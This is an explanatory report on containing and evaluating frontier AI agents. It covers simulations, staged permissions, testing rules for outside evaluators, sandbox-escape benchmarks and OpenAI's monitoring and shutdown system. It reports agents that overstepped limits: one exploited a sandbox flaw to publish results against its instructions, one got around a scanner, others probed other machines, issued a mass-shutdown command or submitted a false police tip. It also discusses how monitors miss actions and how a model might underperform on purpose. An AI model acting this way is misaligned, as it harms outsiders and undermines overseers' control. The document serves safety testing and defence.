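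Some of these aids weaken the guarantee that nothing can leave the simulation. The simulator can run commands in a copy of the code and send requests to real services, so someone has to check that the container is closed and that read-only access can't change anything. A tester simulating an attack could leave out the live services and accept a less convincing simulation.

The replays also cover only the next turn. Mythos 5's real attack developed over more than 1,800 actions, and no stored session from ordinary use would have contained its beginning. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried a longer version where the auditor built a whole session from a real user's first message. Neither of their methods alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, even though the task was real.

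### Comparisons and absolute rates

Simulation works best for comparisons. If two models face the same scenario, many of its flaws affect both, though the result can still be distorted if one model notices the simulation more than the other. Comparisons are most reliable between two versions of the same model. For example, Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a wider set of tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In the 12 scenarios for biased reasoning, this version averaged 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The difference suggests that developers can improve a model's behavior by widening this training.

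Simulation is also good for checking whether a known failure has returned, and Anthropic now runs all three replications before it releases a model. It is less dependable for finding new failures, although Lynch and colleagues found some by trying many invented workplaces. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise with mixed signs of being real and no permitted solution, and its audits did not reveal the problem.

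The 82% comes from runs in which the auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour and every run contained an impossible task, so it does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack somebody in real use. The real rate also depends on how often such situations arise, which Anthropic says it does not know. If the 31% for Opus 5 carried over to real situations of this kind, which is a generous assumption, and one task in 100 created such a situation, there would be about 3 attacks per 1,000 tasks. If only one in 100,000 did, there would be about 3 per million. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

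Recorded data give better estimates of how often misbehaviour occurs, because the sample comes from real use and the developer can check the forecast after release. Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's usual hard prompts where they could, for misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Their method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of these cases, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. Their estimates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rate, although the worst was 21 times too low. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million, and attacks on outsiders by an agent in ordinary use may well be that rare.

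A live connection would not fill this gap either, because a few hundred runs of an artificial exercise are weak evidence about ordinary use, whether the internet is real or not. A simulation is usually good enough to start testing whether an agent is willing to attack an outsider, and when it is, an open network fails the second condition for a proportionate test. The tester should record which model wrote the simulated world, whether any tool was live, and how often the agent called its surroundings fake. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to every safety result, so that readers can judge how far to trust the result.

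## Limited internal use: real work as the test

Simulations and recorded sessions cover only situations that somebody has imagined or that have already come up. To find new situations, a developer can give a new model to a few of its own staff for their ordinary work, with limited permissions and close monitoring. The tasks are real, so there is no simulation for the model to detect. But the model's mistakes also have real consequences, and outsiders are safe only if the permissions are tight enough.

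### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI tried limited internal use in 2026 with a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had announced in May that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model then did things in internal use that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access to it.

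The tests had missed the effects of persistence. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A test designed for models that work in short runs may end before this happens.

In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitting its result publicly.

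OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. This did little harm, and the entrants gained a useful method. But OpenAI could not take the information back, and it might have badly needed to keep a different result private.

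In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions that were not public, and it tried to get them from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt. The model then got around the scanner and told the user what it was doing. OpenAI argues that each step could look acceptable alone, although nobody would have approved the whole sequence.

Both examples are closer to tests than to office work, and OpenAI calls the speedrun an internal evaluation. This weakens the case they make for using real work as a test, because a closed test of the same length might have shown the same behaviour. But someone would have had to think of running that test, and before these cases it was not obvious that a model might spend an hour attacking its sandbox to hand in its work.

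OpenAI made four changes before it restored access:

- It turned the failures into new evaluations, and found that improving on these led to safer behaviour in later use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions during long runs, which its models had been worse at. Anthropic later found a similar weakness when it replayed its own incidents.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops, and can pause it and alert the user.
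- It made it easier for users to inspect a session and see where the monitor had stepped in.

After a pause, the user decides whether the work continues. This is a reasonable way to deal with false alarms, and the deliberately cautious first version seems to have produced several. But the user also wants the job finished, and after a dozen false alarms may well let the work continue when an alarm is real.

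### Replaying the sessions that went wrong

To see whether its new safeguards would catch the misbehaviour, OpenAI reconstructed a small set of the internal environments where it had occurred and ran the model there again. Anthropic later used replays for a different purpose, to learn why its models had acted as they did.

OpenAI reports that they caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It gives no catch rate. It does describe three of the misses:

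- The model started a second coding agent with a setting it did not need, one that removes the usual approval checks.
- It noticed that a resource had disappeared, and explored other machines belonging to the same user without a good reason. It also tried to enter machines belonging to other employees, but failed.
- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have shut down every process it was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

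Two of these seem more serious than "low severity" suggests. The shutdown command did no damage only because it timed out. The search through other machines resembles how Anthropic's internal research model came to break into a real organisation. A monitor is most useful at that stage, when little has happened yet.

The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to these same failures. It could have set some failures aside while designing the safeguards and replayed only those. The number of serious actions in the replays also matters. If there had been 20 and the safeguards had caught them all, the true miss rate could still have been as high as about 14%.

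OpenAI notes that the model does not always repeat its earlier action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the action does not recur, the new safeguards may therefore not be the reason. Running each environment many times with both the old and the new safeguards would show how much difference the changes made. OpenAI does not say whether it did this.

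It concluded that it could restore limited access, and on 20 July it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. On the same day, it was asking Hugging Face to cancel logins that its agents had stolen. The theft does not contradict what it wrote, because those agents were part of a hacking test without this monitor, and most of them ran on what was presumably a different model.

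### Anthropic's agents on public websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed smaller failures on real systems, in four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

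Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed that summer. Most of the cases were forms of what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). OpenAI, which trains its models separately, had run into much the same problem with its long-running model and used the same word for it.

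The best-known case does not fit that description well. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area. It left the name and contact fields empty.

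No restriction seems to have blocked the model here. Anthropic had asked it to invent a task on a page and then do it, and on a page with a tip form, the obvious task is to make up a tip and submit it. A more careful model would have noticed what the form was for. But the designers of the exercise had picked the websites at random, so they could not have known which forms the model would find.

The tip did no harm because the site's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic had no control over that. The police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the event.

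Anthropic had been searching its records for much of that time. For its September report, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic found no further case as severe as the four sets of break-ins it already knew about. A false tip is less severe than a break-in, so that finding could be correct without covering a case like this one.

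The live classifier that Anthropic described on 31 August would probably not have helped either. It blocks a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. Haiku 4.5 was supposed to have internet access and did none of these things, so catching the wrongly submitted forms would have required checking for form submissions.

Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Prokerala describes a narrower restriction on some types of access during testing. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

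The suspension was a sensible first step, since saved copies of webpages would have shown most of what an exercise like the one in Philadelphia could. A copy of the tip form that did not send its contents anywhere would have revealed the same behaviour, so using the live site fails the second condition for a proportionate test. But a suspension of evaluations does not cover staff who use Claude for their own work, and Anthropic's report also included actions from internal use. A guarantee of control is also a poor standard for ending the suspension, because no amount of testing can provide one.

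### Adding permissions in steps

Staged exposure is a more workable standard. The developer starts a new model with very few ways to affect anything outside itself and adds more as evidence accumulates, because the model may be far more capable than expected. If the first tests include running code and writing long messages to staff, the model has many ways to do damage before anyone has read the results. Short written answers to fixed questions give it very few, and these tests are also the cheapest to run. Developers already have most of the tests they need, so much of the change would be reordering them and setting an alarm for unexpectedly high scores.

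OpenAI's return to limited access after a pause is a simple version of this. A fuller sequence might look as follows.

| What the agent may do | Evidence needed before it gets more |
|---|---|
| Answer fixed questions, with no tools | Scores close to what the developer predicted from earlier models |
| Run commands in a closed sandbox | Long runs, some with impossible tasks, in which it stops or reports the problem instead of testing the boundary |
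| Read real code and documents for a few staff, with a person approving every change | A record of the changes people refused, and of what the agent did after each refusal |
| Make changes that staff can undo, inside the company only | Monitors that catch planted violations and past failures kept out of their design, and people who respond to alerts in time |
| Contact outside systems that have agreed to it | Enough sessions without a serious breach to rule out the failure rate that the developer considers unacceptable |

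To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, a developer needs about 3,000 sessions without a failure. If 50 employees each start four sessions a day, that takes 15 working days. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 sessions, or six years at the same pace. Limited internal use is therefore a good way to find common failures, but it provides very little evidence about rare ones, however careful the staff are.

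These figures also assume that the sessions are independent and resemble later use. A thousand ten-minute sessions provide little evidence about how a model will behave when it works alone for three days. The failures in OpenAI's long-running model appeared because it kept going where its predecessors stopped, so the evidence for moving to the next step has to come from runs about as long as that step allows.

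A model would defeat the scheme if it deliberately performed badly in the early steps, or behaved well only while it had few permissions, because it would then move up on false evidence. Developers can partly guard against this by continuing to monitor after each step and by being ready to take permissions back, as OpenAI did. Each new model also has to start again at the first step, so that nobody relies on an outdated judgement of risk, as AISI did in July.

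Some models will only ever be used inside the company, so internal use is their final stage rather than a step towards release. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, discusses a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company intended to keep for internal use only. It also lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Internal use is safe only if somebody is monitoring the agents, and an employee's credentials may give them more access than a customer's would.

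### Real use and people who never agreed to it

OpenAI concludes from its experience that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is hard to dispute, and Anthropic's audits had the same weakness. Limited internal use has it too, because it is also a finite sample of tasks, and the tasks come from an unusual group of people. Employees of an AI company mostly write code and run experiments, and they may never ask for what hospital staff or teenagers would.

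The strongest argument for limited use is that, though it still exposes some people to a new model's failures, it can expose far fewer than an immediate full release would. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 sessions. A developer that runs 3,000 internal sessions will see this about three times and can then try to fix it. If the developer instead releases the model straight to users who start a million sessions a day, it will happen about 1,000 times on the first day.

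The objection is that the few outsiders exposed in the trial did not choose to be. Employees know that they are using an experimental model and can stop. The speedrun's other entrants did not know that an AI company's unreleased model would take part, and the Philadelphia police did not know that a company was having a model practise on their tip line. The police said in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". An investigator who followed up an invented sighting would have taken time from those families, and Anthropic could not have given that time back by reporting the mistake in October.

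This objection is right about outsiders, but it does not rule out real work. OpenAI mostly learned how its model treated instructions, sandboxes and colleagues' machines, and none of that required a route to the public internet. A developer can give an agent real tasks from staff who have agreed to take part and still block everything it tries to send outside the company. The model may notice the block, but many workplaces have similar ones, so it is a much weaker sign of a test than an invented company would be.

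Agents that book, buy or fill in forms are harder to test this way because their tasks require contact with outsiders. A developer could start with websites whose owners have agreed, and have a person approve each submission. It should also enforce limits in software. In another of Anthropic's cases, according to Fortune, the model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. A harness that let the agent fill in forms but blocked the final request would have shown that the model would submit them, without sending anything to the agency.

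## Anthropic's rules for outside testers: writing and checking a test specification

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Claude models had reached real companies from environments that a contractor built, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of those environments. It has since resumed outside cyber tests under the new practices, which it also follows in its own tests.

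Anthropic says its rules are stricter for cyber tests because these tests encourage an agent to persist and look for ways around obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. Customers who use models with the misuse filters on are exempt.

A tester can turn the practices into a test specification, a document that sets in advance what the agent may do, what it may access, and what will end the run.

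### Seven practices and how to check them

Each practice addresses a failure from that summer's incidents. Anthropic has not published a list of records that a tester should keep to show compliance, so the records in the last column are suggestions.

| Practice | Failure it answers | Evidence that would show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Run in a hardened sandbox with no internet, connected only to the model's own API | OpenAI's agents got out through a package server | The network rules in force during the run, and a log of every connection |
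| Verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's environments had a live connection that nobody knew about | A dated record of failed requests to outside addresses, sent from inside the sandbox |
| Have the tested model try to escape, under close supervision | OpenAI's own sandbox tests missed the flaws its agents used | Transcripts of the attempts, their token budgets, and a list of repairs |
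| Confirm that the task is solvable | Many ExploitGym tasks may have had no valid solution | A solution that works in the same environment |
| State the scope as instructions | Anthropic's prompts gave no scope and wrongly denied internet access | The exact prompt, copied from the transcripts |
| Monitor the run live, and end it if the agent leaves the scope | At AISI, unsanctioned activity went on for three days | Planted violations, with the time from each one to the halt |
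| Agree any internet access with Anthropic first | AISI gave its agents open access by choice | A written approval for that model and test, with results from a trial of the monitor |

The first practice leaves one route open, to the API (the service that runs the model), because a harness inside the sandbox cannot work without it. Anthropic wants testers to keep the access keys outside the sandbox, presumably so that an agent cannot make its own API calls. Testers also have to check that any web search tool offered through the API is off, since the sandbox cannot block it.

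It makes sense to repeat the network check before every evaluation, because people change settings and forget them. Anthropic searched recent transcripts from its internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Xbow, a company whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems, once forgot to switch on its guardrails for a lab test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Its agent stole credentials and used them to explore the target's accounts with other services.

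When testers describe a test's scope, Anthropic asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, as happened with Irregular, whereas the claim about access would be false. A direct prohibition also stopped Opus 4.7 in all of Anthropic's replays.

Checking that a task is solvable is easy when someone planted the flaw, because that person knows the solution. Tasks like ExploitGym's, which use real flaws, may have no known solution. Anthropic asks only that a task be solvable "in principle", which seems to allow a few tasks that haven't been proven solvable, provided the tester labels them, limits their budgets and lets the agent report that it is stuck.

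Live monitoring depends on people as well as software. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so a tester's records should include any alarms that reviewers overruled. In this practice, the monitor also reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic's later experiment with the Mythos 5 transcript suggests adding a second monitor that doesn't read the reasoning.

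### A sandbox inside a sandbox

The third practice is dangerous if the model succeeds, which is why Anthropic recommends doing it without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. AISI had already built a test on this principle with a researcher from the University of Oxford. SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, measures whether an agent can break out of a container. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, describe the procedure:

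1. Inspect starts a virtual machine that has no known vulnerabilities and puts a flag in its file system.
2. Inside the virtual machine, it starts a container with a known weakness that the designers have chosen.
3. The agent gets a command line in the container. It knows that it has to get out, but not which weakness to look for.
4. If the agent submits the flag, it has escaped from the container. It is still inside the virtual machine, so it has not reached the computer that runs the test.

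The benchmark has 18 public scenarios, ranging from common configuration mistakes to flaws in the core of the operating system. For each one, the designers wrote a script that retrieves the flag. They also ran a version in which they gave the model the script. This checks the harness as well as the task. Other testers could do the same to confirm that their tasks can be solved.

AISI keeps a set of scenarios private for reasons of security and "evaluation integrity", according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, so a high score on them may partly reflect memory.

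In the original tests, each model had five attempts at each scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18%. The large models did well on weaknesses that a security professional could exploit in under half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, but no model succeeded at the two highest levels.

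Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A sandbox that holds for an hour may therefore fail over several days, so a tester should probe it with at least the token budget of the real runs.

These results were soon out of date. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every scenario at least once in five attempts when the researchers raised the limit to 100 million tokens. Marchand and colleagues compare this 100% with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, but the 56% counts single attempts, and a model is more likely to solve a scenario if it has five attempts. Mythos Preview failed 14 times, which implies a success rate of about 84% over 90 attempts. Its token limit was also 40 times as high. The improvement is still very large, because no earlier model had solved the hardest scenarios.

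In all 14 of those failures, the agent had crashed the sandbox, which then stopped responding. These crashes partly explain why larger budgets seemed to stop helping on the hardest scenarios, so the levelling-off may not reflect a limit on what the models can do. In other tests, a crashed sandbox is a good reason to halt and read the transcript, since a failed escape may have caused the crash.

During the benchmark's development, models found four routes to the flag that the designers had not intended, two of them through an oversight in the set-up of the outer machine. The designers closed all four. The containers could also reach the internet, although the agents had no search tool. The outer machine protects the tester's computers, but not outsiders, from an escaped agent, so a tester who borrows this design should block network access first, as Anthropic's practices require.

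### Why a clean result is weak evidence

SandboxEscapeBench uses only documented weaknesses, and every successful escape in the March results exploited one. This makes the scores comparable, but a sandbox with none of the 18 weaknesses can still have a flaw that nobody has found. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet in July through such flaws. Anthropic's practice goes further because it has the model probe the tester's actual sandbox, where it may find a new flaw.

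If probing finds no escape, the number of attempts matters a good deal. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true chance of escape could still be as high as about 1% per attempt. If it is 1 in 10,000, the tester had only a 3% chance of seeing an escape in those 300 attempts, but 10,000 later runs would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. Anthropic recommends probing at length for this reason. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which they were not at OpenAI and AISI.

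A model may also fail to escape because it stopped trying, and such a failure is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. In the March tests, GPT-5.2 gave up before using its budget in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 never did. A tester can check for this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the sandbox and asking the same model to escape from the copy. If the model finds the planted weakness but nothing in the real sandbox, its failure to escape is stronger evidence that the real sandbox is secure.

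The probe should cover the whole setup, including the package store, the log server and anything else the sandbox can reach. In its 2025 report on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing controls individually and together, because parts that work alone can fail in combination. OpenAI's container blocked direct connections, but the weakness was in the service next to it.

### One task, three specifications

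The following specification is an invented illustration and does not come from Anthropic or any other tester.

The tester has planted a flaw in an old image-conversion program that runs on a target server. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve a flag. It needs analysis tools that don't come with a standard sandbox. The tester wants to know whether the model can do this with the tools an ordinary attacker would have, and plans 100 runs of up to ten hours each.

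Some terms are the same in all three versions:

- **Scope.** The prompt tells the agent to act only on the target server and to contact no other system, even one it can reach. The second version adds the cache to this list, and the third adds named download sites.
- **Stopping.** The agent may report a broken task and stop without losing marks.
- **Solvability.** On the day of the test, the tester's own script retrieves the flag, using only software that the agent can get. During each run, the harness checks every five minutes that the target still responds.
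- **Separation.** Each run has its own machines and cannot read another run's files.
- **Monitoring.** A monitor that has a copy of the scope reads every action and can end the run. A named person receives its alerts.

| | Packages loaded beforehand | Approved cache | Live access with a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester can observe | Whether the agent can exploit the flaw with the tools supplied | Also, which of several hundred approved packages it chooses | Also, how it finds tools that the tester did not think of |
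| What could leave | Nothing, if the sandbox holds | Nothing directly, but a badly built cache could pass on requests or carry messages between runs | Anything the agent sends before the monitor reacts, including information in download requests |
| Checks before the run | Requests to outside addresses fail, and the model has tried to escape | The same, and the cache is read-only, has no outside connection and exists as a separate copy for each run | A filter blocks logins, uploads and forms, the monitor has caught planted violations, and somebody outside the team has approved the access |
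| What ends the run | An outside connection, a crashed sandbox, a dead target or the time limit | The same, or an attempt to change the cache or to reach another system through it | Contact with a site not on the list, a crash, a dead target, the time limit, or a monitor or duty officer who stops responding |

The first version answers the tester's question. Its weakness is that somebody may forget to include a tool, which would make the model look less able than it is. But the transcripts will contain the agent's failed attempts to install whatever was missing, so the tester can add those packages and repeat the runs, which takes some time but puts nobody at risk.

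The second version is worth the extra work only if the choice of tools is part of the question. The third version would fail the second condition for a proportionate test here, since the tester did not ask how the model searches the internet. The third version also depends heavily on when the monitor acts. Anthropic's own classifier blocks a flagged action before the harness carries it out. A monitor that reads the transcript a minute later can prevent the agent's second message to a stranger, but not the first.

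### Who approves an exception

Anthropic accepts that some evaluations need internet access. In those cases, it will work with the tester to determine whether they can "reliably detect and halt" runs that leave the declared scope. This requirement is useful, and AISI's July test would have failed it because nothing was monitoring the agents as they worked.

But it only addresses whether the tester can stop a bad run, not whether the test needs the internet at all. AISI's new policy starts by requiring staff to justify internet access. A good rule would require testers to justify the access first and then to be able to stop a bad run, because no monitor catches everything and an unnecessary connection isn't worth even a small risk.

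The rule also leaves the decision with two parties that both want the test to go ahead. The developer is usually waiting to release a model, and the tester wants a realistic result. Outsiders have no part in the discussion, including those within what Chris Canal, head of the testing firm EquiStamp, described to Axios as the "blast radius" of a model with internet access. A third person, such as a security officer with no stake in the result, could hold a veto. For a government institute, that person could come from another agency.

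Anthropic was also still writing companion practices for partners who use Mythos 5 outside evaluations. That model runs without cyber safeguards too, so the same question about exceptions will come up in ordinary work.

### Whether strict instructions hide the tendency

A stronger objection to the practices is that they may keep testers from seeing how a model behaves without explicit limits. If the prompt tells an agent exactly where to stop and it stops, the tester learns only that it follows clear orders, which real users often don't give. Anthropic warned in May that capable models can get round "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

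Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives an idea of the size of this effect. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, reduced the rate by up to 96%.

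*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, gives figures for a system prompt that described the sandbox, stated the limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. The prompt cut the rate by 68% to 96%, depending on the model, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. A tester who used only this prompt would therefore see very little of a tendency that appeared in 21% to 32% of the same scenarios without the prompt.

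Reaching outside is not always serious, so Siren separately counts cases where a model used what it found without a reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed to. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios, and the newest models did it in 0.6% to 1.6%. The scenarios are designed to tempt models, so these figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

The objection is right about propensity evaluations, but it doesn't justify leaving the scope out of a capability evaluation. A test of whether a model can exploit a flaw loses nothing useful when the prompt tells the model to leave third parties alone. For a propensity evaluation, the tester can run the same task with and without the scope instructions and report both rates. The version without them should run only where the agent can't reach real systems or people, as in Siren, which places its 26 weakened sandboxes inside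 a hardened one and simulates its internet services.

Instructions do not hide everything, either. In ScopeBench, agents often ignored a stated limit when they could not finish the task within it. A rate of 2% would also mean about 20 cases in 1,000 runs. The Australian government's guide *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Siren's results support this, even though its prompts worked well.

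### Whether small evaluators can afford it

In July 2026, before these rules, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development were already leaving outside evaluators short of money and time.

The computing cost of probing a sandbox depends mostly on the token limit per attempt. Many attempts on SandboxEscapeBench cost about $1 with the 2.5-million-token limit, so 300 attempts would cost around $300. With a limit of 100 million tokens, the same number could cost up to about $12,000 at the same price per token, and the newest models may cost more. A government institute can easily afford this, but a small nonprofit that tests several models a year might struggle to.

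Staff time is probably the larger expense. Anthropic wants close human supervision while a model tries to escape, and someone has to be available to respond to alerts during runs that can last more than a day. Three people working eight-hour shifts could cover one day, but those three may be most of a small evaluator's technical staff.

Free software reduces the work of building the environment. AISI has published Inspect, its sandboxing tools and an engineering guide that a single researcher can use. According to AISI, Apollo Research, which also evaluates frontier models, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial because Inspect offered features that "would take us months to build ourselves". However, a bug in a shared sandbox could compromise containment in many evaluators' tests at once.

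The developer could also pay for a sealed environment, or provide one that it maintains. This would be fair, since the developer sets the rules and benefits from the test. But an evaluator who works on the developer's machines is less independent, and the developer might be able to watch the test as it runs. The developer could avoid most of this problem by paying for an environment that a third party operates.

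### The search for a common standard

Anthropic's practices bind only the organisations that test its models. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that Meta's models also reached outside systems from environments run by Irregular, after configuration errors there. A contractor that works for several developers could face different rules for each, or apply the strict ones only to the client that asked for them. Researchers have called for common standards and external audits. Morris adds that methods for securing test environments are largely understood, but that cost and competition discourage developers from using them.

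Existing standards mostly deal with other matters. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, concentrates on evaluations that software grades. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, bases its principles on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and presents them as a way to ensure transparency and integrity. On 10 September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed a June brief on security practices for AI agents but nothing published since the incidents on containing tests.

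Two government bodies have gone further since August. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, sets out a plan to develop shared practices with industry that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

The Australian guide, published a month later, is closer to a usable standard. It covers tests with reduced safeguards and adds two steps that Anthropic's practices do not specify: giving agents only short-lived credentials that the tester can quickly revoke, and testing the emergency shutdown before it is needed. Any evaluator could test the shutdown by starting a harmless run and timing how long it takes to stop.

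## OpenAI's rebuilt research environment: isolation, live monitoring and shutdown

On 20 September 2026, a monitor at OpenAI detected that a model in training was reaching the internet, but the automatic emergency shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The Hugging Face break-in had already led OpenAI to spend two months rebuilding the systems in which it trains and tests models. It has since added a central way to stop any run.

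### Why the layers have to be independent

In July, a single package server separated OpenAI's agents from the internet. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes three of the boundaries in the new design. A sandbox limits what the agent can touch, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer it runs on, and network and cloud controls cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. After the September failure, OpenAI also added blocks at two independent layers.

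According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the rebuilt environment is meant to ensure that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not by itself open a way to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, the access rights that an account holds all the time. It requires the stronger sandboxes for software that runs model-written code or could be compromised by a model's output. A scorer might be an example of the latter, since it has to open whatever the agent submits.

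Some tasks need material from the web. For high-risk work, OpenAI supplies cached (previously saved) internet content, so the agent can read a page without contacting the site.

Suppose an agent's request must pass two network controls, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a gap the agent can find. If the gaps are independent, the chance that both controls have one is 1 in 10,000. Suppose both controls also let through traffic to a package server that the agents need, and the server has a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw the agent can use. An agent that takes over the server gets past both controls, so the overall chance that it can get through rises to about 1 in 99, roughly a hundred times higher. A third control would not help if it made the same exception. Two controls are also not independent if one engineer copies the same list of permitted addresses into both, because one wrong entry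 then opens both.

OpenAI keeps testing the boundaries by having several of its strongest models work together to get out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says their findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these gaps in a supervised test than during a training run, but the results also show that OpenAI should not fully trust any single boundary in the design.

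### From a suspicious token to a stopped run

The August post, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) and reports on the shutdown system describe how the company now monitors its frontier models while they run.

1. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, check every token the model produces.
2. If they find something suspicious, a reviewing model looks at it, and then automated investigators that use more computing power. These read the agent's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
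3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless those teams can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. The order to stop goes to Control Room, a central system that tracks research jobs. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks its permission and refuses.

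The stages keep the number of alarms manageable. Suppose that agents take 10 million harmless actions in a day, and that each of three stages passes on 1% of those it sees. People then have 10 false alarms to review, compared with 100,000 if there were only one stage. But every stage can also miss dangerous actions. If each one passes on 90% of the dangerous actions it sees, about 27% never reach a person.

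The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change because it reverses the burden of proof. Staff let an ExploitGym run continue after June's alert, which was genuine. Under the rule, they would have had to show that it was a false alarm.

Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to stop a job because of a cache in the permission check, which OpenAI is working to eliminate, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service returns. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to others.

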